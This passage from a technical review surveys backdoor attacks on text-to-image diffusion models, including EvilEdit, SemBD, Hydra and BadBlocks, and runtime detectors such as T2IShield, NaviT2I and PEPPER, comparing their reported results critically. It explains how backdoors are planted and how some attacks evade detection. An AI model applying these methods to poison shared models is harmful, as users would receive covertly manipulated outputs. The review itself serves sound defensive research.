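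### EvilEdit and its whitelist

EvilEdit needs no training. It applies TIME's closed-form edit to all 32 key and value matrices, with the trigger as the source and the target as the destination. If the trigger is a phrase, its individual words form a whitelist that the edit protects, as UCE protects chosen concepts. This works for a trigger such as "beautiful cat" because "cat" has a slightly different vector after "beautiful" than it has alone, so the edit can change how the matrices map one vector and preserve how they map the other.

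This is harder when the two vectors are more similar. Suppose "cat" alone is $(1, 0)$ and "cat" after "beautiful" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. We want to change the output for the second vector by some vector $d$ and keep the output for the first fixed. If we ignore $\lambda$, which keeps the new matrix close to the old one, the change to the matrix must have the form $d\,p^T$ with $p \cdot (1,0) = 0$ and $p \cdot (0.8, 0.6) = 1$, which gives $p = (0, 1.67)$. If "beautiful" had less influence and the second vector were $(0.98, 0.2)$, we would need $p = (0, 5)$, an edit three times as large.

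The second entry in this example comes from "beautiful", so the edit would move "beautiful dog" too. In a space of 768 dimensions, the edit can more easily respond only to the combination, but the risk remains. Wang and colleagues show that their edited model still draws a flower for "a photo of a beautiful flower". They don't report results for beautiful dogs or horses, which would be a harder test.

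When Wang and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.001, the backdoor still worked, but the model became useless for clean prompts.

Some targets, such as a particular photograph, are hard to describe in words. For these, a variant called EvilEditVTA first uses Textual Inversion to find a text vector from which the clean model generates the target image. The closed-form edit then gives the trigger that vector's keys and values. Unlike the Textual Inversion attack on the text encoder, this adds no vocabulary entry for a defender to find.

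The search takes about five minutes. When the target was a photograph of a zebra, the classifier detected a zebra in all 1,000 test images. But any zebra would have counted, so the result doesn't show whether the variant achieved its aim of producing images that resemble the photograph.

EvilEdit's 100% success rate also comes from one trigger, one target and one prompt template. In the same test, Rickrolling reached 98.4% and the DreamBooth form of personalisation reached 69.8%. EvilEdit's advantage over Rickrolling is therefore mostly convenience, because it takes a second instead of a minute and needs no data, while Rickrolling uses 635,561 captions.

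Wang and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives reuse by fine-tuning the altered model on captioned pictures of Pokémon. Their introduction reports a success rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps of full fine-tuning, but their results section reports up to 80% after the same number of steps, and the accompanying plot runs to 15,000. The backdoor clearly survives some retraining, but it is unclear how much. Pokémon pictures also do little to retrain the model on what a cat looks like. Fine-tuning on cats might do more damage to the backdoor, as some of the dog LoRAs did to TWIST.

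### Moving the context along with the object

An edit that only replaces one object with another can produce odd scenes. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *REDEditing*, give the prompt "a man feeds a cat" for a model whose backdoor turns cats into zebras. EvilEdit puts a zebra into the picture, but the rest of the scene may still suit a cat, and such pictures look wrong. Their method, REDEditing, therefore moves related attributes along with the object:

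1. A language model lists pairs of matching attributes for the trigger and the target. Cats eat fish and zebras eat grass, for example.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares the descriptions, and the program keeps up to 20 of the most closely related pairs.
3. A closed-form edit maps all the trigger's attributes to the target's at once. It also protects the target itself, so that "zebra" still produces a zebra.
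4. A scaling factor balances the two parts of the formula, which otherwise depend on how many tokens each description has.
5. A last correction uses the main directions of the trigger's own vectors.

Guo and colleagues call the last step knowledge isolation and justify it as moving the trigger's output as far as possible from its old value. It isn't obvious why that should protect unrelated prompts, but adding it did improve the results. Starting from EvilEdit, with a success rate of 82.0% and an FID of 45.48, steps 1 to 3 brought these to 86.6% and 33.29, the scaling factor to 88.1% and 30.77, and the last step to 91.3% and 25.34. The advertised 11% improvement in success rate is relative and amounts to 9.3 percentage points.

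Editing only the value matrices gave a success rate of 85.9%, and editing only the key matrices gave 78.4%, which fits the rule of thumb that values control what appears. Editing a single layer was much less effective, with success rates of 24.6% for the first layer and 32.2% for the last.

The FID in this comparison was 136.75 after editing only the first layer and 25.34 after editing all of them, which is puzzling because editing one layer should disturb clean prompts less. Guo and colleagues explain that unedited layers mix the old meaning with the new one and produce meaningless pictures, but that can only happen when the trigger is present. The FID values in this test may therefore describe images generated with the trigger.

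### A meaning as the trigger

SemBD replaces the fixed trigger phrase with a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Any wording of that scene should activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues define the scene by a subject, an action, an object and a place, and write 11 prompts that word it differently.

They then use distillation, with a frozen teacher and a trainable student, as in Rickrolling. The teacher receives the target prompt, and the student receives one of the 11 trigger prompts and learns to produce the teacher's keys and values. Training changes only the key and value matrices. A second loss term penalises any difference between the two models' outputs on a fragment of a trigger prompt, so that part of the scene alone doesn't activate the backdoor.

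Both terms are squared errors of a linear function of the matrices, so a formula like UCE's could in principle solve the problem directly. Chen and colleagues instead use 800 steps of gradient descent. Stopping there probably keeps the matrices near their old values, as $\lambda$ does in EvilEdit.

A language model wrote 100 new test prompts about the same scene, and all of them produced the target on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average success rate over five other pairs of scenes and targets was 99.9%. With only a few trigger prompts in training, the success rate was low or unstable, so the matrices generalise less well from a single wording than the closeness of paraphrases might suggest.

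The fragments are essential. Without them, incomplete prompts activated the backdoor in 78% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. With them, the rates fell to 3.0% and 5.7%. But Chen and colleagues built these test prompts from the same kind of fragments that they used in training. When they removed one part of the scene from newly written prompts, false triggers were more common:

| Missing from the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
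|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Place | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Nothing, but the scene is only similar | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The backdoor on SDXL thus activates in more than a third of cases where the scene has no cat. Unlike most trigger phrases, a scene like this is also something people might request, so a victim is more likely to activate the backdoor and someone is more likely to notice it.

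The targets contain several objects instead of one, mainly to avoid the attention patterns that some detectors look for. On clean prompts, the edited model's images differ more from the clean model's than EvilEdit's do, with an LPIPS of 0.33 compared with 0.19. They also match their prompts slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 25.32 compared with 26.82.

### Three groups, three sets of scores

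Each of the three papers on closed-form or distilled edits tested the same older attacks. The table gives the attack success rate and, in brackets, the change in FID from that paper's clean model.

| Attack | Wang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 47.5% (+0.36) | 42.6% (+27.05) | 53.6% (−0.06) |
| Personalisation | 69.8% (+4.90) | 61.1% (+21.68) | 74.5% (−0.06) |
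| Rickrolling | 98.4% (+0.95) | 80.4% (+10.64) | 97.6% (+0.32) |
| EvilEdit | 100% (+0.13) | 82.0% (+26.01) | 100% (−0.28) |
| REDEditing | – | 91.3% (+5.87) | – |
| SemBD | – | – | 100% (−0.66) |

The groups rank the attacks in broadly the same order. BadT2I works about half the time in each group's tests, but the groups are all its competitors and had little reason to tune it.

The three tests disagree sharply about side effects. Every older attack does far more damage in Guo and colleagues' test than in the other two, probably because of something in their set-up. They used the single word "cat" as the trigger, which leaves EvilEdit without a whitelist, but this can't explain the damage from BadT2I. Their main results also match their row for Stable Diffusion 2.1, while the other two groups tested version 1.5. REDEditing may well improve on EvilEdit, but this test is weak evidence of that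 because every competing attack damages the model so badly in it.

### Training only the key and value matrices

*Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* returns to training on pictures but limits it to the key and value matrices. Its method, AttnBackdoor, uses three to six photographs of the target with captions such as "a photo of [V] apple". As in the personalisation attacks, the pictures don't match the words. The model learns to draw one particular object and not just its class, so the attacker gains control over detail.

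Without countermeasures, the model learns to draw the target for apples in general, and 85.3% of images for prompts without the trigger contained it. The researchers then added an equal number of ordinary apple pictures, generated by the clean model and captioned without "[V]". This cut false triggers to 11.2%, or about one image in nine, which a user would still easily notice. The attack success rate dropped only from 94.2% to 91.0%. The 97.2% in the abstract comes from a test with a teddy bear as the target.

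The paper reports that its method changes about 5% of the parameters. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of the two models tested, the key and value matrices make up only 2.2% of the U-Net, so either the 5% figure or the description of the method is wrong.

The same paper presents SemBackdoor, which makes a rank-one edit to a feed-forward matrix in the text encoder. The edit uses ReFACT's formula, including the matrix $C$ that protects ordinary words. Planting a backdoor took 133 seconds, and the success rate was 98.6%. SemBackdoor changed clean pictures less than AttnBackdoor did, with an LPIPS of 0.11 versus 0.25 and an FID of 28.64 versus 38.48.

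SemBackdoor worked best in the first six layers, with about 98% success, and much worse in the last three. Like DiffQuickFix, it takes the new value from the target prompt, which probably explains why both methods do badly in later layers.

Both backdoors faded during up to 7,000 steps of LoRA training on the Pokémon pictures, but AttnBackdoor lasted longer. The researchers conclude that backdoors in the U-Net survive better than those in the text encoder. In each case, though, they trained the same kind of matrices that held the backdoor. A user who trains a LoRA only for the U-Net would leave SemBackdoor's matrix unchanged, so SemBackdoor could outlast AttnBackdoor.

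### How little of the network is enough

BadBlocks plants a backdoor by training only a small part of the U-Net. Wu and colleagues freeze the rest and train selected layers in the half that enlarges the grid, where they found that the final stage matters most. These layers have 18 million weights, compared with the 859 million trained in BadT2I. With 20,000 training samples, this reduces the graphics memory needed from 18.5 GB to 5.6 GB and the training time from 7.5 hours to 1.4. The attack also ran on a gaming card with 12 GB of memory.

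The success rate was above 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision 4.0. FID rose slightly on the first and fell slightly on the other two. Wu and colleagues measured success by how closely the output matched a given target picture, so the model had to reproduce one picture rather than draw a kind of object in new scenes. This may be why the final stage is enough. It works at the highest resolution and may be able to output one fixed picture regardless of what the earlier stages produced.

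Training more stages didn't help, and training too many weakened the backdoor. The stage contains convolutional layers, attention blocks and normalisation layers, and at least two of these types had to be trained together, though the paper is inconsistent about which two. If fewer than 10% of the training samples carried the trigger, the target picture was poor quality.

The 18 million weights are nearly as many as the 19.2 million that EvilEdit changes in one second. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to the effort an attack takes, which depends much more on whether the attacker has to train. The number is also little help in predicting which weights are enough for an attack to work. Guo and colleagues' closed-form edit of the last cross-attention layer mostly failed, while training the whole last stage succeeded almost every time.

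Normal training picks a random denoising step for each sample, but *STEDiff* reports that only a limited number of steps matter for planting a backdoor, and that the gradients are concentrated in certain weights. An attacker who trains only on those steps and weights can work up to 15 times faster and needs 82% less graphics memory. These patterns also leave traces that a defender's detector can look for. *STEDiff* and *BadBlocks* publish their code from the same account, so they are not independent confirmations of each other.

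### How few pictures are enough

*Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% with ten poisoned samples. The triggers are ordinary words in natural sentences, such as "cat" in "A mouse and a cat", and the targets include a chessboard and a plain coloured surface. As with TWIST, ordinary requests would soon expose such a backdoor.

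A common word such as "cat" is a difficult trigger because the model was trained on many pictures of cats and has to unlearn a strong association. Before fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues change the pixels of the target pictures, too slightly for people to notice, so that CLIP's image encoder places the pictures closer to the triggered prompt. Fine-tuning on these pairs then has to change the model less. The preparation uses only CLIP, so the attacker doesn't have to redesign it for each image model.

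Ten samples are fewer than BadT2I's 500, but the personalisation attacks need only four to six photographs and EvilEdit needs none. The difference between ten pictures and 500 matters little to an attacker who has the weights and does the training. It would matter more to one who could only add pictures to somebody else's training data. But then the ten samples would be mixed with thousands or millions of ordinary ones, including many of real cats, and a success rate measured after training on a small set is weak evidence of how well the attack would work in that setting.

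### Many backdoors in one model

People fine-tune, merge and re-upload shared models, so one model could pick up backdoors from several attackers, and these can interfere with each other. Suppose two attackers apply TIME's formula one after the other, and their triggers have unit vectors with a dot product of 0.6. The second edit then moves the first trigger's output 60% as far as it moves the second trigger's output. As a result, the first trigger no longer produces its own target but something between the two targets.

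EvilEdit inserted five backdoors in a single calculation, and they still succeeded in 99.5% of cases. But each added backdoor moved the images for clean prompts further from the originals, and Wang and colleagues note that too many would make the model unusable. UCE broke down in a similar way once somewhere between 100 and 500 artists had been erased.

*Awakening the Hydra* describes the same problem in backdoors that attackers plant by fine-tuning. Earlier research called the collapse in quality "implosion". Wang and colleagues attribute it to two conflicts. Different attackers may tie the same word to different targets, so that training pulls the model in incompatible directions. The attention maps of the affected words may also overlap, so that the model no longer matches each word to its part of the picture.

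Their method, Hydra, ties each trigger to one source concept. A rare word next to "stop sign" might produce a speed limit sign, but the same word next to "dog" should have no effect. This already reduces conflicts, because each backdoor applies to fewer prompts. Hydra adds two further measures:

- An evolutionary search tries out rare words and keeps those whose vectors are close to the target and disturb the other concepts least. It works like breeding, with the best candidates serving as the starting point for the next round.
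- Training has two stages. The first teaches the text encoder to keep the triggered concepts apart, with one loss that classifies them and another that pulls each towards its target. The second trains the diffusion model on clean samples, poisoned samples and samples meant to stop the trigger from acting where it shouldn't.

With eight attackers and 500 pairs of source and target concepts, Hydra reached a success rate of about 95% and largely preserved the quality of clean images. With this many pairs, it has an advantage over the closed-form edits because it trains much more of the model and doesn't have to fit 500 changes into matrices with 768 input dimensions.

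Wang and colleagues assume that the attackers don't coordinate, but searching for triggers that leave the other backdoors alone seems to require knowing what those backdoors are. A later attacker could perhaps test for existing ones, but an earlier attacker can't know what others will add. The 95% is therefore best read as what is possible when every attacker uses Hydra. A model modified by several careless attackers would more likely have a few backdoors that only partly work and produce visibly worse images.

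## Detecting a backdoor while the model runs

A user who downloads a backdoored model doesn't know what the trigger is. Most runtime defences therefore check each prompt as the model processes it and flag suspicious ones. These checks can detect a backdoor only when somebody activates it. Other defences rewrite every prompt to try to break any trigger it contains.

### Attention maps that look alike

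T2IShield uses cross-attention maps to detect triggers. Normally, a word's map roughly outlines the thing it names in the picture. Wang and colleagues found that in the averaged maps of triggered prompts, the other words' maps had taken on the shape of the trigger's map. They call this assimilation and suggest that the trigger has to suppress the rest of the prompt to produce its target, such as a bolt of lightning instead of the apple the prompt describes.

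The simpler of T2IShield's two tests measures how much the maps differ from each other. For a prompt of $L$ tokens with maps $M_1, \dots, M_L$ and average map $\bar M$, it computes

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i - \bar M\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. T2IShield flags a prompt if $F$ is below 2.5.

The next table shows three invented cases with two words and a picture of only four positions:

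| Case | Map of word 1 | Map of word 2 | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different places | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Same place, similar strength | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.05 |
| Same place, different strength | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.40 |

In the last case the two maps have the same shape, but $F$ is still fairly high because one is much stronger. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in VillanDiffusion, while Rickrolling made the maps similar in both shape and strength.

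The other test therefore looks at which positions vary together. It writes each map as a list of numbers, compresses the list to 20 entries, and computes how every pair of entries varies together. If $s_{i,a}$ is entry $a$ of map $i$ and $m_a$ is the average of that entry over all the maps, the covariance of entries $a$ and $b$ is

$$C_{ab} = \frac{\sum_i (s_{i,a}-m_a)(s_{i,b}-m_b)}{L-1}$$

Without the compression, the first case above gives a covariance of −0.5 between positions 1 and 4, because one is strong where the other is weak. In the last case, only position 1 varies. A linear classifier, trained on 3,000 ordinary and 3,000 triggered prompts, then uses the logarithm of the covariance matrix to classify a prompt as ordinary or triggered.

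Wang and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with another 3,000 prompts of each kind, using triggers and targets that had not appeared in training. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, recall is the share of triggered prompts that the test flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
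| | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

Both tests raise many false alarms on VillanDiffusion. If each model was tested on equal numbers of ordinary and triggered prompts, these precisions mean the norm test flagged almost half of the ordinary ones and the covariance test almost a quarter. The rate was lower in the study of the sentence-structure backdoor, where the covariance test flagged 6.3% of prompts on a clean model. But if one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, even that rate would give about 63 false alarms for every real one.

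A defender may also face an attack missing from the classifier's training data. When the classifier was trained only on VillanDiffusion prompts, its recall on Rickrolling fell to 67.6%. The norm test, which only needs a threshold to be set, still reached an F1 of 94.7% in the same situation.

Either test takes a few hundredths of a second at most, but the model has to finish the picture first.

### Searching for the trigger

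Once T2IShield has flagged a prompt, it looks for the trigger by cutting the prompt in half:

1. The model generates a picture from the first half, and CLIP compares it with the original picture.
2. If the similarity is above a threshold, the search continues in that half. Otherwise it tries the second half in the same way.
3. This repeats until one token remains. If neither half reproduces the picture, T2IShield treats the prompt as a false alarm.

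With a similarity threshold of 0.85, the search reached an F1 of 86.4% on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary prompts. It took about 39 seconds per prompt on a graphics card that generates one image in 14 seconds, so it is too slow to run on every prompt. T2IShield then tries to erase the trigger from the model.

The search assumes that a single token can reproduce the whole target picture. If the trigger is "beautiful cat", cutting between the two words would leave the full phrase in neither half, and the search would wrongly reject a correct alarm. Cutting the prompt also breaks triggers that consist of a sentence structure. If the backdoor replaces only one object, half the prompt may produce such a different scene that the similarity drops below the threshold, even though that half contains the trigger.

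### Backdoors without assimilation

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, examined the maps for three attacks and saw assimilation with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion but not with Textual Inversion. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PEPPER*, report that assimilation is also absent with EvilEdit. Textual Inversion and EvilEdit each replace one object and leave the rest of the scene alone, so the other words still have something in the picture to attend to.

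Other attackers deliberately avoid leaving this trace. Training for the sentence-structure backdoor penalises unusual attention maps, and the meaning-based backdoor SemBD uses targets with several objects.

Later studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. In three separate evaluations on EvilEdit, T2IShield's norm test had AUROCs of 57%, 51% and 36%, and its covariance test had 64%, 58% and 45%.

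One of these studies measured an AUROC of only 5.5% for the covariance test on the sentence-structure backdoor, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The test ranked almost every triggered prompt as less suspicious than an ordinary one, so reversing its ranking would have given 94.5%. The penalty seems to have made the triggered maps unusually varied. A detector that flagged maps at both extremes might catch this backdoor, but it would raise more false alarms.

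### Signals from the first few steps

A detector may be able to work before the image is finished, because the layout settles early. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks how the attention maps change from one denoising step to the next, focusing on the end marker, whose vector summarises the prompt in CLIP. In an ordinary prompt, attention soon moves from the end marker to the important words, so the end marker's map changes faster than the average map. When the prompt contains a trigger, the end marker's map changes more slowly.

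The simpler version of Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA) measures this directly. If $M_i^j$ is the map of token $i$ at step $j$ and the end marker is token $L$, the score is

$$\sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\left[\lVert M_L^{j+1}-M_L^{j}\rVert_F - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\neq L}\lVert M_i^{j+1}-M_i^{j}\rVert_F\right]$$

and a low score counts as suspicious. The best settings were $t=3$ and $s=2$. A more elaborate version treats the maps as a network in which similar maps influence each other more, and solves a differential equation for how their states develop. Both versions finish within about six denoising steps and take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, a tenth to an eighth of T2IShield's time on the same card.

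Wang and colleagues planted six backdoors with each of five attacks, used four of the six to set up their detector, DAA, and tested it on the other two. The elaborate version of DAA reached an average F1 of 79.5%, compared with 41.5% for T2IShield's norm test. Much of this gap comes from the threshold. On the sentence-structure backdoor, the norm test ranked the prompts well, with an AUROC of 94.1%, but its old threshold of 2.5 missed nearly all the triggered prompts, so its F1 was only 0.7%. They had set DAA's thresholds using the same kinds of attack it was tested on. The average AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, differed less, at 87.7% for DAA and 80.0% for the norm test.

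DAA had an F1 score above 96% on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but only 60.5% on BadT2I. That is lower than the 66.7% a detector would get by flagging every prompt in a balanced test.

They also tried an attack designed to evade the detector, which uses EvilEdit's formula but leaves the end marker out of the edit. This lowered the detector's AUROC only from 86.0% to 82.8%, while the attack success rate dropped from 80% to 56%. An attacker who trains the model could instead add a penalty on the end marker's behaviour, as the sentence-structure attack does for assimilation. That might reduce the success rate less.

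In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues detect a backdoor using only the first denoising step. They show that changing the prompt affects the denoiser's prediction most at the start. When they switched between a triggered and an ordinary prompt partway through generation, the picture matched whichever prompt came first, even if that prompt was used for fewer steps.

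Their detector, NaviT2I, tests each word in turn:

1. It replaces one word with padding and runs the first step again. It skips common words such as "the", which make poor triggers because they occur in so many ordinary prompts.
2. It measures how much the outputs of the denoiser's layers change.
3. It divides this by the change in the text embedding, since removing an important word should have a larger effect.
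4. It divides the largest result by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter. A high ratio means that one word has an unusually strong effect.

Suppose the results for six words are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.1. The top quarter contains 1.2 and 3.1, the remaining four average 1.0, and the score is 3.1. NaviT2I flags a prompt if its score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If the clean scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, this rule flags about 11.5% of clean prompts.

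On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I averaged an AUROC of 96.3% across eight settings of five attacks, compared with 78.0% for T2IShield's covariance test. It was weakest against EvilEdit, at 85.5%. Checking an average caption takes about seven denoising steps, one for the full prompt and one for each of its six content words. This took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield. Checking a very long prompt could take as much computation as generating a whole picture.

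A trigger spread over many words is harder for NaviT2I to detect because no single word stands out. Zhai and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that reacts to Bible-style language, but it worked in only 28.5% of cases and also went off in 16.3% of ordinary ones. They suggest that U-Nets may be poor at picking up such features. The sentence-structure backdoor avoids this difficulty because it is in the text encoder. In a later test, NaviT2I's AUROC on it was only 54.9%. SemBD also succeeds with a trigger spread over a whole scene, even though it is in the U-Net, but none of these detector studies tests it.

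### Disturbing the prompt or the attention

The detectors described so far need access to the model's weights, which someone using an image generator over the internet doesn't have. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses only prompts and finished pictures. It adds unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, generates a picture for each version, and measures how similar the pictures are. The additions should change the picture a lot if the prompt is ordinary, but very little if a trigger controls the picture.

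Guan and colleagues' mathematical argument for this assumes that clean outputs vary more than triggered ones. It also concerns small amounts of random noise added to the model's input, not a phrase added to a prompt. Given that assumption, the method should work when the target takes over the whole picture, as in VillanDiffusion, where its AUROC was above 95% in all three later comparisons. With EvilEdit, its AUROC was between 43% and 53%. Even if "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, adding "Iron Man" to the prompt can still change the picture by adding Iron Man. When the trigger is a sentence structure, an added phrase can also break that structure and switch the backdoor off.

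UFID is slow because it generates several images per prompt. Zhai and colleagues used four, which took 33 seconds, and Wang and colleagues used 15, which took 47 seconds on a faster GPU.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, leave the prompt unchanged and disturb the cross-attention instead. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

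$$R^\lambda = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

Here $S$ holds the scaled products of queries and keys, and $R^\lambda$ is the layer's output. A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the token with the highest score.

The three-token example from the section on cross-attention shows the effect. "A", "beautiful" and "cat" had scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the output was $(6.99, 0.33)$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the output becomes $(4.62, 0.60)$, and with $\lambda = 7$ it becomes about $(9.99, 0.00)$. If a trigger already had 99% of the attention, concentrating it further would change almost nothing. For two tokens with weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, scores $a$ and $b$, and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the response to a small change in $\lambda$ is

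$$\frac{dR^\lambda}{d\lambda} = p_1p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

A backdoor can alter any of these quantities, so triggered prompts may produce a stronger or weaker response than ordinary ones, depending on the attack.

SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 and records how much the outputs change over the first five steps. A small network learns from 1,000 clean prompts what normal responses look like, and SET flags any prompt whose response is too far from normal in any direction. This may be why it detects the sentence-structure backdoor well, even though that backdoor made T2IShield's maps abnormal in the opposite direction from usual. SET's AUROC on that backdoor was 92.9%, compared with 78.3% for the next best detector. SET's average AUROC over five attacks was 95.1%.

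SET ranked the prompts well but classified only 64.9% of them correctly for the sentence-structure backdoor and 65.1% for EvilEdit, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was low because the boundary SET had learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place.

SET is also very sensitive to its settings, which makes the 95.1% hard to trust. With 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the average AUROC fell to 44.5%, and with 1,500 it was 70.1%. Using three denoising steps instead of five gave 42.0%. None of the 18 variants that Li and colleagues tried scored above 77.6%. There is no obvious reason why 200 more clean prompts should make a detector so much worse, so the default settings probably suit the particular attacks tested. A defender facing an unknown attack couldn't tune the settings to match it.

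### How well the tests agree

Three of these studies tested earlier detectors on the same attacks. All three found VillanDiffusion fairly easy to detect and EvilEdit difficult, but their results for the same detector differ widely on other attacks. The table shows some of the largest differences in AUROC.

| Detector and attack | Wang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
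| UFID, Rickrolling | 98.3% | 72.9% | 37.4% |
| T2IShield covariance, BadT2I | 50.3% | 62.1% | 99.8% |
| T2IShield norm, sentence structure | 94.1% | – | 40.9% |
| DAA (elaborate version), BadT2I | 61.3% | – | 97.3% |
| NaviT2I, EvilEdit | – | 85.5% | 70.8% |

All three studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model version isn't the cause. Different targets may explain part of the gap for BadT2I, since Wang and colleagues made it replace an object, while Zhai and colleagues made it add a patch of pixels. The number of pictures may matter for UFID. Prompt selection also matters, because Wang and colleagues removed all triggered prompts whose pictures failed to show the target. In each study, the researchers' own detector ranked first on average, which is a reason to wait for an independent test before relying on any of these detectors.

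### Rewriting every prompt

A defender can rewrite every prompt without first deciding whether it is suspicious. Textual perturbation, a method from Chew and colleagues, replaces look-alike characters with the Latin letters they resemble, swaps words for synonyms or translations ("white gato"), and inserts or deletes letters at random ("beautful car"). On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the success rate of the Rickrolling and Textual Inversion attacks from 100% to zero, and that of VillanDiffusion from about 100% to about 30%.

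FID on clean prompts improved in every case, by 6 to 13 points. But FID, computed here on pictures of faces, doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt, so the improvement doesn't show that misspelling prompts makes a model better. The researchers also chose different settings for each attack, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack.

They attribute the success to the trigger's position among the text vectors. A Textual Inversion attack moves the vector for "beautiful car" close to the target but leaves the vector for "beautiful automobile" where it was, so a near-synonym of the trigger is safe.

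A year later, Chew and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that a backdoor also affects phrases similar to the trigger. After EvilEdit had tied "beautiful cat" to a zebra, "pretty neko" still produced a zebra. The difference between the attacks explains both observations, since Textual Inversion leaves all other words unchanged, while EvilEdit also affects words whose vectors overlap with the trigger's.

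Their second method, PEPPER, therefore moves further from the original words. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, replaces phrases with ones that differ in meaning but describe something that looks similar. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". The model also adds small details, because longer prompts weaken some backdoors. The substitution idea comes from a trick for evading content filters, in which "watermelon juice" stands in for blood.

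The clearest comparison uses an EvilEdit backdoor with "mb pen" as its trigger. CLIP judged whether each picture showed the target.

| Change to the prompt | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for half the words | 100% | 36.57 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 100% | 11.19 |
| Textual perturbation | 63% | 85.11 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 37.95 |

Textual perturbation had a far worse success rate and image quality here than in its original paper. Random letter changes can turn "pen" into "pan" or "cat" into "car", which gives the user the wrong picture even when there is no backdoor.

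In a broader test with 100 longer captions, PEPPER kept the attack success rate at 3% or below for Rickrolling, Textual Inversion and EvilEdit. EvilEdit already failed on these captions without a defence, so its result is little evidence that PEPPER works. With PEPPER, VillanDiffusion's success rate ranged from 3% for the trigger "sks" to 81% for "latte coffee". UFID stopped the "latte coffee" backdoor completely, and using UFID and PEPPER together kept the success rate of every tested backdoor at 9% or below.

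PEPPER also has drawbacks for ordinary users. Except against VillanDiffusion, its FID in this test was about 32, compared with about 23 to 24 for T2IShield (lower is better). A user who asks for a latte may also want a recognisable latte rather than another beige drink. PEPPER worked about as well with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the rewriter, so users can run the rewriting on their own computers.

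Rewording the prompt would probably disable a trigger based on sentence structure, but PEPPER may not help against SemBD, because PEPPER tries to preserve what the picture should show and SemBD's trigger is the scene itself.

### The methods compared

The compute figures come from different graphics cards, and the results come from different tests, so neither column gives an exact ranking. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 unless the table names another version.

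| Method | Signal | Access needed | Cost per prompt | Attacks and models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | similarity of attention maps | weights | one picture | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion | F1 86.5% |
| T2IShield, covariance | how the maps vary together | weights, triggered examples | one picture | same | F1 88.9% |
| DAA | change in the end marker's map | weights, triggered examples | about 6 steps | five attacks; Rickrolling also on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision 6 | AUROC 87.7% |
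| UFID | similarity of pictures from varied prompts | prompts and pictures | 4 to 15 pictures | three later comparisons, one including Stable Diffusion 3.5 | AUROC about 90% claimed, 46–77% on average in later tests |
| NaviT2I | effect of removing one word | weights, clean prompts | about 7 steps | five attacks; Rickrolling also on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | AUROC 96.3%, or 85.0% in a later test |
| SET | response to scaled attention | weights, 1,000 clean prompts | about 30 steps, from its default settings | five attacks | AUROC 95.1% |
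| Textual perturbation | none, changes every prompt | prompts | text processing only | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, Textual Inversion | success cut from about 100% to 0–30% |
| PEPPER | none, changes every prompt | prompts | one language-model call | four attacks, Stable Diffusion | success 0–3%, but up to 81% for VillanDiffusion |

### What a detector can read under joint attention

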